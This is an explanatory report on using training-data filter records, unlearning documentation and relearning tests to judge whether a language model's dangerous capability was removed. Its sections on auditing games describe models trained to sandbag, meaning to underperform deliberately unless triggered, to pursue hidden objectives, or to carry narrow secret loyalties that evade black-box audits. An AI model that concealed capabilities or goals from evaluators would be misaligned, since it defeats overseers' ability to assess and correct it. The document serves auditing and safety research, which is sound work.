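# Training data and method documentation as evidence that an AI capability was removed

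## What it means to remove a capability, and which records bear on it

Developers of large language models sometimes state that a model cannot help with a particular kind of dangerous work, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The two main ways to remove such a capability are pretraining data filtering, which takes the subject out of the data before training begins, and unlearning, which changes the trained model so that it loses the knowledge. People outside the company usually judge the result by a test score. The developer also has evidence that outsiders cannot get by testing the model: a record of what it filtered out, a description of the unlearning method, training logs, saved copies of the model from different points in training, and the results of its own evaluations.

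### One score, three kinds of model

A standard public test in this area is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues presented in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The published version has 3,668 questions, down from 4,157 in an early draft. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, counts 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Each question offers four answers, so a model that guesses scores about 25 percent. A public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard, so the questions cover subjects that are close to the dangerous material or lead up to it. Li and colleagues checked this substitution on 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low score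 probably lacks the knowledge that misuse requires, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

Suppose three models each score 26 percent on the biology questions. The first never learned the subject because its developer filtered the training data well. The second learned it and then lost it through unlearning. The third still has the knowledge but does not show it when asked a plain question. Li and colleagues' interpretation of a low score is correct for the first two models but not the third. They themselves noted that an unlearned model might keep hazardous knowledge and refuse to answer.

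A capability is *never learned* if the model did not acquire it during training. It is *erased* if the model acquired it and later lost it, so that regaining it takes about as much work as learning it for the first time. It is *hidden* if it is still in the model and does not show in ordinary tests but returns with little effort. The condition about relearning comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, which treats it as the gold standard for removal and describes such removal as elusive so far. On this definition, an erased capability and one that the model never learned should look alike to anybody who attacks the finished model, but they have different training histories, which are in the developer's files.

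Whether a capability is hidden or missing affects how much it takes to bring it back. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its refusal training, can bring out a hidden capability but not a missing one. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, is a stronger threat. It easily strips away refusal training, as Shah and colleagues point out, and Li and colleagues concede that it can also put filtered knowledge into a model that never had it. In that case, though, the attacker has to supply the material and pay for the training. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone fine-tune it without the developer's monitoring, and stealing them lets the thief do the same. Shah and colleagues therefore see some value in partial suppression for closed models, whose weights stay with the developer.

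A capability can also return without an attacker. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods, includes cases where harmless later changes to a model partly undo the unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that removed content returned after fine-tuning on innocuous data that did not contain it. A developer that keeps training a model after unlearning therefore has to check again whether the capability is gone.

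### Capability and tendency

The definitions above concern what a model can do when someone competent tries to get it to do so. Refusal training mostly changes what the model tends to do in ordinary use, so a model that declines every question about a subject may still be able to answer them well. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that such training has a shallow effect compared with pretraining, including one finding that most of the effect lies in the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response.

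Many tests of unlearned models also measure what a model tends to do. Deeb and Roger (2024) argue in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that tests of a model's outputs measure its propensity to use the knowledge targeted for removal, and miss knowledge it retains but does not use. Evaluators try to close this gap through elicitation, using better prompts, tools, fine-tuning or more computing time until the score reflects what a motivated attacker could get from the model. In work by Glazunov and Brand, cited by Shah and colleagues, tools and step-by-step reasoning raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark up to twentyfold. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows when to stop, since further improvement is always possible.

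Evaluators can at least avoid refusals by testing a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that the safeguards around a deployed model can obscure the upper limit of its capability, which puts evaluators who can only use the public product at a disadvantage.

### Where erasure begins

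Since erasure is defined by how hard the capability is to recover, the direct test is to try to recover it. In a relearning test, the evaluator fine-tunes the model on the removed subject, or on something close to it, and measures how fast the capability returns. A quick return suggests that the capability was hidden rather than erased. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms used in the test: the *forget set* is the data that the method is supposed to remove, the *retain set* is the data on which the model should keep its performance, and the *relearned model* is the model after the evaluator's fine-tuning.

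Deeb and Roger mainly object that relearning tests lack a reliable baseline. If a score recovers after a given number of fine-tuning steps, the model could have recovered old knowledge or learned the subject afresh. The natural comparison is a control model whose training never included the material. *UNO* (2025), a paper on image generators, made that comparison and found opposite results on two datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the unlearned models gained less than the control, but on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, they all gained more. For a large language model, such a control would require a second pretraining run, which few developers would pay for.

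Feng and colleagues add that a relearning test can teach the model what the test is supposed to detect. They fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors, and its accuracy rose on questions about other invented authors it could not have known about, because it picked up patterns the questions shared. A relearning test can therefore make removal look less effective than it was, so a developer who disputes a bad result may be right.

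Researchers also disagree about where to draw the line between erased and hidden knowledge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay as they are. By that rule the common unlearning methods do erase knowledge, although the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of it. Shah and colleagues' cost condition would classify many of the same models as "hidden". The two rules would also give different verdicts on one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025). Unlearning lowered a model's score on the forget set from 78.90 to 0.00, and four kinds of attack that involved no retraining left it there, but relearning raised it to 78.21. The looser rule may be good enough for a model that the public can only query. It reveals very little about a model with open weights, which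 users can retrain, so the cost condition is the one to use there.

Deeb and Roger offer a stricter definition, in terms of information. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or from 1949. Let *Y* stand for the answer, *θ* for the weights after training and *U* for the unlearning procedure. Then *U* has fully removed the fact if and only if

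I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

which means that the unlearned weights carry no information about the answer. Had the true year been the other one, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. This works well for isolated facts. A capability rests on many facts that a model can partly guess from one another, together with some skill in combining them, and there the definition gives little help.

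*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", uses the term *derived capability* for a competence that plausibly came from the forget set and extends beyond the examples in it. Such a competence can survive unlearning, so a model might no longer reproduce any of the removed documents but still reason in the way it learned from them. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) addresses the same problem by limiting its definition of unlearning to concepts and behaviours for which one can identify a definite part of the training data and ask what the model would be like without it.

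Many actual models fall somewhere in between. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes levels of unlearning. The lowest is behavioural suppression, where the outputs stop but the knowledge may persist. Above that, the model's internal representations are weakened, but partial recovery may still be possible. True forgetting would hold even against an attacker with full access to the weights, and the survey describes it as an open challenge. The survey places most methods based on gradient updates at the lowest level.

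Sorting every piece of training data into harmful and harmless is expensive and, Shah and colleagues expect, somewhat inaccurate, so a filtered model has probably learned part of the subject from harmful data that the filter missed. It will also have learned related science that the developer meant to keep. "Never learned" is therefore a matter of degree, and a careful developer would say roughly how much harmful data got through.

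### The stages of training and the record each one leaves

A developer makes a model in stages, and the model can gain or lose a capability at several of them. The table lists the stages in their usual order, with the records a developer could be expected to have for each.

| Stage | What the developer does | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gathers web pages, books, code and other text | Lists of sources, dates, dataset versions |
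| Filtering | Removes documents or passages on a chosen subject | Filter record: rules, classifiers, thresholds, error rates, and what came out of which stage's data |
| Pretraining | Trains the model on the bulk of the data | Training logs, compute records, checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) |
| Midtraining, also called annealing | Continues on smaller, higher-quality or specialised data | A separate data list, its own filter record if there was a filter, further logs and checkpoints |
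| Post-training | Fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests; may apply unlearning or suppression | Fine-tuning data, description of the method, forget and retain sets, weights before and after, any helpful-only model |
| Safeguards around the model | Adds monitoring, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on who may use what | Settings and test results for the filters, access rules, usage logs |

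Internal evaluation results can come from any of these stages, and they mean little without a note of which checkpoint the developer tested.

The claim that a model never learned a capability applies to every training stage that changes the weights. A developer could carefully filter its web data and then, in midtraining, use a collection of scientific papers that contains the same information. A filter record for pretraining alone would be accurate but would not support the claim. Midtraining deserves particular attention because its datasets are small enough to seem unimportant, yet developers choose them for their concentration of expert material.

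Saying that a capability was erased means that the model once had it and later lacked it, so the claim needs records from before and after the change. Safeguards around the model do not change its weights, so a capability behind an output filter is still present, however well the filter works.

The files also have to identify which weights a claim is about. Li and colleagues suggest that a developer might serve the unlearned model to the general public and keep the original for approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers. The statement "we removed this capability" would then be true only of the public model's weights.

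### Kinds of access

Auditors have borrowed terms from software testing to describe access, including who can see these records. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to set out the full scheme with records included. *Black-box* access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and read the outputs. *White-box* access lets an auditor inspect the weights, the activations (the model's internal signals as it runs) and the gradients used in training, and also fine-tune the model. *Grey-box* access covers the many levels in between, which give a partial view of the internals.

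The paper also describes *outside-the-box* access, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system: methods, source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal evaluations. This information can range from a model card, the short public summary that accompanies many releases, to the full documentation of a training run. In the paper's comparison of techniques, an auditor with white-box access can run every listed attack and fine-tuning test but cannot evaluate the data or the methodology. An auditor with only the records can evaluate those but cannot run the tests.

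The labels have since shifted a little. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning under white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* places it under grey-box. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count training data as part of white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues classed it as "outside-the-box" access. When a developer says that an evaluator had "white-box access", it is worth asking whether that included the training data and permission to fine-tune.

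Brundage and colleagues also give the most detailed current list of what an auditor might ask for. Under access to the system, they include fine-tuning and helpful-only variants. Under information about the system, they include training data summaries, training documentation, a model's lineage and checkpoint histories, compute records for comparing declared with logged use, and evaluation results with their prompts, scoring rules and logs. They also list organisational evidence, such as decision logs, board minutes and staff interviews, which could show who decided to filter a subject and what they knew at the time.

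The authors call the list non-exhaustive, and it lacks entries for two records that bear on claims about removed capabilities, filter records and the documentation of an unlearning method. An auditor could ask for both as training documentation, but a developer could satisfy the list with a summary of the training data that doesn't mention what was taken out.

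## What records add to testing the model

A model may score low on a capability test because the capability was never learned, was erased, or is hidden. To tell which, an auditor needs evidence that would differ among the three cases. A relearning test and the developer's records can each provide some of that evidence.

### What each state predicts

| Evidence | Never learned | Erased | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
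| Score on an ordinary test | Low | Low | Low |
| Filter record | Covers every stage that changes the weights, with few misses | No filter for the subject, or one that missed a lot | Same as for an erased capability |
| Checkpoint scores over time | Near chance from start to finish | Rise during training, then fall when the developer applies unlearning | Rise during training, then fall at unlearning or refusal training; may stay high in a helpful-only model |
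| Method used | Filtering before training | Unlearning that changes the weights enough to make relearning expensive | Refusal training, shallow unlearning, or no removal method on record |
| Speed of relearning | Slow, as for any model new to the subject | Slow, at about the cost of first learning | Fast |

The filter record and the checkpoint scores can show that a model never learned the subject. They do little to distinguish an erased capability from a hidden one, because in both cases the model learned the subject and its scores later fell. Relearning speed can reveal a hidden capability, but it cannot distinguish an erased capability from one the model never learned. An auditor therefore needs both the records and a test of relearning speed.

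The method is a weaker clue, because a developer who uses an unlearning method to erase a capability may only suppress it. The method can still be a warning sign. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studies sandbagging, in which models conceal their capabilities during evaluation, and lists shallow unlearning among the ways a developer could produce such a model by mistake.

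Checkpoint scores can also mislead. A curve may stay flat because the early checkpoints could not follow the question format, which is one reason to ask how the developer ran the tests as well as what the scores were.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each piece of evidence should change an auditor's mind. The auditor starts with a prior probability for each state and multiplies it by a likelihood, the chance of seeing the evidence if that state were the true one. Dividing by the total makes the results add up to one:

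P(state | evidence) = P(evidence | state) × P(state) ÷ Σ P(evidence | s) × P(s),

where the sum runs over the three states *s*. All the numbers that follow are illustrative, not measurements.

Suppose the auditor starts with 0.3 for never learned, 0.2 for erased and 0.5 for hidden. The model then gets a low score on WMDP. All three kinds of model would produce that score equally often, so the probabilities stay where they were. (The score does count against a fourth possibility, a model that has the knowledge and shows it openly.)

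Next, the auditor runs a relearning test and the capability does not return. Let the chance of that result be 0.9 if the model never learned the subject, 0.6 if unlearning erased the capability, and 0.1 if the capability is hidden. The second chance is lower than the first because real unlearning may leave traces that speed up relearning. Multiplying these chances by the earlier probabilities gives 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05, and dividing by their sum, 0.44, gives updated probabilities of about 0.61, 0.27 and 0.11.

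The developer then hands over a filter record and checkpoint scores that stayed flat throughout training. If the auditor has good reason to trust these files, the likelihoods might be 0.8 for never learned and 0.05 for each of the other states. If the files could easily be false, a developer whose model did learn the subject might produce them too, and the likelihoods might be 0.8 for never learned and 0.4 for each of the other states.

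| Evidence so far | Never learned | Erased | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Low score | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Low score, no recovery in the relearning test | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| The same, plus a trusted record | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same, plus a record that could easily be false | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Readers worried about misuse will care mostly about the last column, because restoring an erased capability takes an attacker about as much work as building one the model never had. The relearning test lowers the probability of a hidden capability from 0.50 to 0.11. A trusted record lowers it further to 0.01, but a doubtful one lowers it only to 0.07.

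The reason is that the trusted record is 16 times as likely to turn up if the model never learned the subject as it is otherwise, while the doubtful record is only twice as likely. It would take four independent doubtful records to match one trusted record, and files from the same company are rarely independent. Checking one record properly may therefore be more useful than collecting several. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and at the lower levels auditors rely more on what the company gives them. They describe the lowest level as the peak of current practice, so the doubtful case is probably closer to what an auditor can expect today.

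Records also don't justify skipping the relearning test. Without its result, the probability of a hidden capability would be about 0.09 with the trusted record and about 0.38 with the doubtful one.

Suppose the developer has a trusted filter record, but the capability comes back quickly in the relearning test, with likelihoods of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The probabilities are then about 0.48 for never learned, 0.08 for erased and 0.45 for hidden. Never learned and hidden are almost equally likely, so it is sensible to look for a mistake. The filter may have missed a dataset, or the relearning test may have taught the model the subject, which Feng and colleagues showed can happen.

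If a developer can prove that a model's scores were high before unlearning and low afterwards, this all but rules out that the model never learned the subject. But the developer would have the same records whether unlearning erased the capability or merely hid it, so the records don't change the odds between the two. In the example, the odds of erased to hidden start at 2 to 5, the relearning test moves them to 12 to 5, and the unlearning record leaves them there. A developer who claims erasure therefore depends more on tests than one who claims to have filtered the data.

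Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the record and the test result are independent given the model's true state. That assumption would fail if the developer set out to deceive, since a company willing to falsify a filter record might also train its model to resist the relearning test.

### Choosing which tests to run

Records also help auditors decide what to test. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who know what a developer found internally can focus on complementary tests instead of repeating the developer's. They add that auditors can better judge a developer's attempt to fix a flaw if they have the fine-tuning data and the weights from before and after the fix.

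Records could help an auditor test whether a capability was removed. If the filtering records don't cover midtraining, the auditor should test the subjects in the midtraining data. A forget set shows which material the developer targeted, and therefore which related material the developer may have left out. The auditor can also compare the model with its weights from before unlearning, which show how capable it used to be.

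Records of a developer's fine-tuning code and settings can also save an auditor time. Developers often choose these after weeks of trials, as Casper and colleagues point out, and an auditor without the records has to repeat that work. More seriously, if poor settings make the fine-tuning fail in a relearning test, a hidden capability will stay hidden and the auditor may conclude that it is gone.

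Auditors with access to the data can find things that the people who assembled it overlooked. Casper and colleagues cite two audits, by Birhane and colleagues and by Thiel, that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content in widely used training datasets. An auditor checking a filter would be looking for the same kind of oversight.

### What auditing games have found

Some of the experimental evidence comes from auditing games, in which one team plants something in a model and another team tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had a red team train a hidden objective into a language model. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and the paper reports that three found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that in Marks and colleagues' work, sparse autoencoders,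 which break a model's internal signals into readable features, could recover hidden objectives, while asking the model directly never succeeded under realistic conditions. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists training data analysis, which includes keyword search, semantic search and clustering, as one of three complementary approaches to such audits, alongside black-box and white-box techniques.

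The count of three teams out of four does not show how much the training data contributed. The game also concerned a planted objective, which is a tendency, rather than a removed capability. Checking a removal requires becoming confident that something is absent, whereas an auditor looking for a planted objective succeeds by finding one thing.

Lamerton and Roger compared questioning with data inspection more directly. They fine-tuned models to encourage users towards extreme acts that favoured a particular politician, but only under narrow conditions. Five black-box techniques never detected this behaviour when the auditor did not know which politician was involved. When the auditor did know, the highest detection rate for any technique on any model was 17 percent. They then mixed the harmful training examples with harmless conversations, making the harmful share 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 percent,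 and had another language model rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. Among the conversations given the highest rating, five of seven were harmful in the 12.5 percent mixture, three of five in the 6.25 percent mixture and one of three in the 3.125 percent mixture.

These counts are very small, but one harmful example is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker might craft data that gets past such monitoring. The method also gives much weaker evidence that a subject is absent from the data. If a perfect monitor read 100 random documents and found nothing on a forbidden subject, the true share could still be about 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In a training set of a billion documents, that would be 30 million.

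*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an automated auditor with access to the fine-tuning dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model. If the auditor notices a worrying pattern in the data, it can question both models about it. The same kind of access would suit an audit of unlearning.

Taylor and colleagues ran the game that comes closest to the problem of hidden capabilities. The red team prepared five models for the blue team to audit. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, scored below their real ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The other three were benign, though two of these had odd habits meant to mislead the blue team. Under the rules, the blue team had the weights but not the training data or the red team's methods. The rules also forbade it to work out which original models the five came from,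 because it could then have compared scores before and after.

The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours without being able to fine-tune anything. It classified one model in five correctly and judged only Cedar fit to deploy. With 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two in five correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration raised Cedar's scores sharply, which let the blue team identify it. But some benign models also improved, and the blue team continued to suspect one that gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions.

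Records would probably have prevented some of these errors. Yew, a benign model, was a small public model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The blue team expected higher scores from a model of that apparent size and put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95 percent. A record of where Yew came from would have explained its scores.

Oak, an even better example, underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises, which are practice hacking challenges. The blue team suspected Oak at first, but changed its mind when fine-tuning on other tasks didn't change Oak's score on those exercises. Later analysis showed that fine-tuning on the exercises themselves would have raised the score by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team had run out of time to try this. The red team had created the behaviour by training Oak on imitation capture-the-flag tasks, so even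 a quick look at the training data would have suggested fine-tuning on the exercises. This is an inference from how the game went, since no blue team played it with access to the records.

Under the game's rules, a benign model could not score more than five points below its original on any task. Taylor and colleagues needed this limit because they had no reliable way to verify that a model had actually lost a capability. Two benign models had dropped by around ten points on the capture-the-flag exercises during fine-tuning, and the red team excluded that task for those models because concealment would have been hard to rule out.

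*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to want the method documentation, although it varied the auditor's tools rather than its access to data. The researchers built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an automated investigator look for the behaviours. Its most successful tool generated many text fragments for the model to continue. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in more than 80 percent of runs on models trained on documents describing it. The gains were modest for models trained on example conversations, and largely disappeared when stronger training against confession followed. Someone who knows how a developer trained a model can therefore judge how much weight to give an audit that finds nothing.

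### The case for judging the finished model

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare four things an auditor might see: the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the trained model. Their main objection to relying on training data is that the same dataset can yield models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on the architecture, learning algorithm and settings. The training procedure and the architecture have the same limitation. Only the trained model gives evidence about the particular system people will use, so they conclude that auditors should always at least be able to query it.

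Cen and Alur do see value in the other kinds of access. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional content. They suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have pushed the company to justify or drop that choice.

Their objection applies to some claims of removal more than others. Models trained on the same dataset will learn different things from it, but none can learn an arbitrary fact that the data neither contains nor implies. A good filter record is therefore stronger evidence about isolated facts than the objection suggests. It is weaker evidence about skills that a model could piece together from related material. The objection applies fully to claims of erasure, because the same unlearning method with different settings can leave one model with a hidden capability and another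 without it.

Cen and Alur are less convincing when they write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. They are contrasting AI systems with human employees, who can misreport their preferences during an audit. But Oak's performance depended on a small formatting detail in the prompt, so an auditor who used only the usual format would not have measured what the model could do.

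On a stricter view, only the finished model's behaviour under strong elicitation matters. Google made a related claim about source code in 2021 while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Taylor and colleagues offer better support for the stricter view. They found that fine-tuning restored hidden performance more reliably than it identified which models were underperforming, so they suggest that developers prioritise robust elicitation over detection.

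The worked example partly supports this. If a stronger relearning test had a 0.01 chance of missing a hidden capability, instead of 0.1, and it recovered nothing, the probability of a hidden capability would fall to about 0.01 without any records. That is as low as the probability reached with the weaker test and the trusted record together. A test that good would make most of the documentation unnecessary for anyone who cares only about what an attacker could extract.

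The main question is whether evaluators have such a test. The fine-tuning that worked in Taylor and colleagues' game used correct demonstrations of the task, and they caution that nobody may be able to produce these for open-ended work such as research. For weapons-related subjects, the demonstrations would themselves be hazardous. Taylor and colleagues also warn that their models, which the red team locked on purpose, may be easier to unlock than models that conceal their abilities without being made to.

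Cen and Alur want the wider kinds of access to show how the developer reached its decisions and whether it followed good practice, which even a perfect test of the model would not reveal. They propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. If the presumption is that a capable model still has the dangerous capability, the developer must produce the evidence against it, and a low score would not be enough because it is equally likely in all three states.

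## Records of pretraining data filtering

When a developer claims that a model never learned a subject, the most important numbers in the filter record are recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of documents on the subject that the filter caught, and *precision* is the share of removed documents that were on the subject. Low precision removes useful data and may weaken the model in neighbouring fields, but a claim of removal depends mainly on recall, because the dangerous documents that the filter misses stay in the training set. Recall is also much harder to measure, because those documents are scattered among hundreds of millions that the developer kept.

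### How the Deep Ignorance filter worked

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed record of this kind so far. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They used the biology that the WMDP benchmark covers as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

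The first step of the filter was a list of keywords. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the 24,453 scientific papers on the target subject collected for WMDP's unlearning experiments. The model then reviewed the terms and dropped those with no bearing on biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms. All other documents stayed in the training data without further review.

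The second step was a classifier, a small model that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It gave each flagged document a score between 0 and 1. The filter removed documents that scored above 0.0105, a threshold the researchers chose because it removed about 5 percent of the midtraining data. Another version of the filter used the same classifier with a threshold of 0.5 and removed only 2.02 percent, so readers can learn very little from a record that names the classifier but omits the threshold.

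The study compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter removed every flagged document without using the classifier. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining.

| Stage | Documents | Removed by the strong filter | Removed by the weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 409,935,485 | 8.42% (about 34.5 million) | 8.42% (about 34.5 million) |
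| Midtraining | 89,061,637 | 9.36% (about 8.3 million) | 4.96% (about 4.4 million) |

To keep the proportion of scientific text similar, the researchers replaced removed midtraining documents with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had passed. A record should list these replacements because the model was trained on them and they are borderline cases, where filtering mistakes are most likely. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter used less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

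The record is good but contains an ambiguity. The paper mostly gives the keyword rule as "two or more" terms, but in one place it implies "more than two". A document with exactly two terms would be flagged only under the first rule. Readers can resolve this by checking the published code, which they could not do if the developer had released only a summary.

### What the filtered models knew

On the full set of WMDP biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.79 percent and the two filtered models scored about 40 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, but the filtered models' higher scores may not reflect knowledge of biology, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. When they showed three other language models the answer choices without the questions, all three picked the right answer to the same 405 of the 1,273 questions.

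The researchers therefore set those 405 questions aside and reported the other 868 separately. They also ran a version of the test that does not show the model the four choices together. Each answer is scored by how likely the model is to produce it as a continuation of the question, and the most likely answer counts as the model's choice. This version leaves out questions that make no sense without the choices.

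| Questions | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| The 405 that models could guess | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% |
| The other 868 | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |
| 1,076 with each answer rated separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |

With the strong filter, the same model scores 40 percent on one version of the test and 24 percent on another. The second figure is probably the better measure of the model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models scored lower only because they were less used to multiple-choice questions, by giving filtered and unfiltered models extra practice. Each gained about two points, so the gap remained. They also found that training filtered models on deliberately false biology often raised their test scores. False text should not teach correct facts, so they suspect that the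 models had become better at exploiting the shortcuts.

The relearning test gave stronger evidence. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models twice on all 24,453 papers, for about 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning. Earlier safeguards, applied after pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. One of these is circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, but the same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores.

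This is consistent with a model that never learned the subject, and the researchers could compare it with an otherwise similar model that did. A $476,000 computing contract covered all of the pretraining runs for this comparison.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps many. An attacker who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. The researchers expect the shortage of good training text to be the greater obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

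Filtering did much less when the missing knowledge was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. Models with circuit breaking often failed even though the abstract contained the answer, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. A filter record therefore supports a claim about what is in the weights, but it cannot show that a model with a search tool would be unable to help. O'Brien and colleagues note, however, that a person who could find the passage with a search tool could also find it without the model.

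O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works for tendencies that require no precise knowledge, such as producing toxic text. They tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. Compared with its unfiltered counterpart, the model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt.

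### What outsiders can check

O'Brien and colleagues released the filtered and unfiltered models, including copies saved between pretraining and midtraining, along with their filtering code and links to the training data. An outsider can repeat the relearning test with the unfiltered models as the control. Comparing the saved copies would also show how much a model learned about the target subject in each stage.

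The researchers withheld the removed documents as a precaution and redacted the criteria the language model used to label documents as dangerous. The removed documents would mostly help an outsider measure precision, while measuring recall requires examining the documents the filter kept. The missing criteria are a bigger problem than the missing documents, because without them an outsider cannot tell whether the filter should have removed a document it kept.

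The paper prints a few of the removed documents, including a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. O'Brien and colleagues admit that the filter probably removed many harmless documents.

The keyword list reportedly caught about 98 percent of the target documents in the labelled test data. Most of those documents were scientific papers from the WMDP collection or a language model's rewrites of them as lectures, articles and exams. The test was fairly easy because the keywords came from the same collection.

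The researchers also added some web documents to the test data, which raised recall from 98.02 to 98.21 percent. But they took these documents from those the keyword list had already flagged, and the published counts are consistent with the list catching all of the roughly 1,000 added target documents. Documents chosen this way cannot be used to measure what the list misses, so its recall on ordinary web text remains unknown.

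O'Brien and colleagues say they did not measure the filter's errors on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They infer from the drop in WMDP scores that recall was high enough. This inference is reasonable for the biology that WMDP covers, but the collection used to build the filter's keyword list includes papers that WMDP's question writers had used. If a dangerous topic is absent from that collection, the filter could miss it and WMDP scores would not show the failure.

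### Anthropic's study and the meaning of "33%"

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's test of filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its own pretraining data. The researchers trained models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. With their chosen filter, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 ± 0.4 percent to 30.8 ± 0.4 percent, which the paper describes as a 33 percent reduction relative to chance.

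The calculation subtracts chance, 25 percent, from both scores:

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The filtered model's margin over chance was about 33 percent smaller than the unfiltered model's, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. Subtracting chance is sensible, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors when the margin is this narrow. If both scores were off by 0.4 points in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25 percent or as high as 41 percent.

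The calculated reduction also depends on the format of the test. The same formula gives a reduction of 47 percent for O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter on the 868 harder questions. When the model rates each answer separately, the reduction is slightly over 100 percent, because the score fell just below chance. A relative figure is hard to interpret without the raw scores and a description of the test.

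Chen and colleagues' more useful finding for record-keeping concerns the choice of classifier. They tried six ways of detecting harmful documents and compared most of them by F1, a score that combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

The researchers had no labelled documents to test on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model of the time, produced the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. A helpful-only version of it produced the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then classified these documents using written instructions and achieved an F1 of 0.96, the best of any method. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.94.

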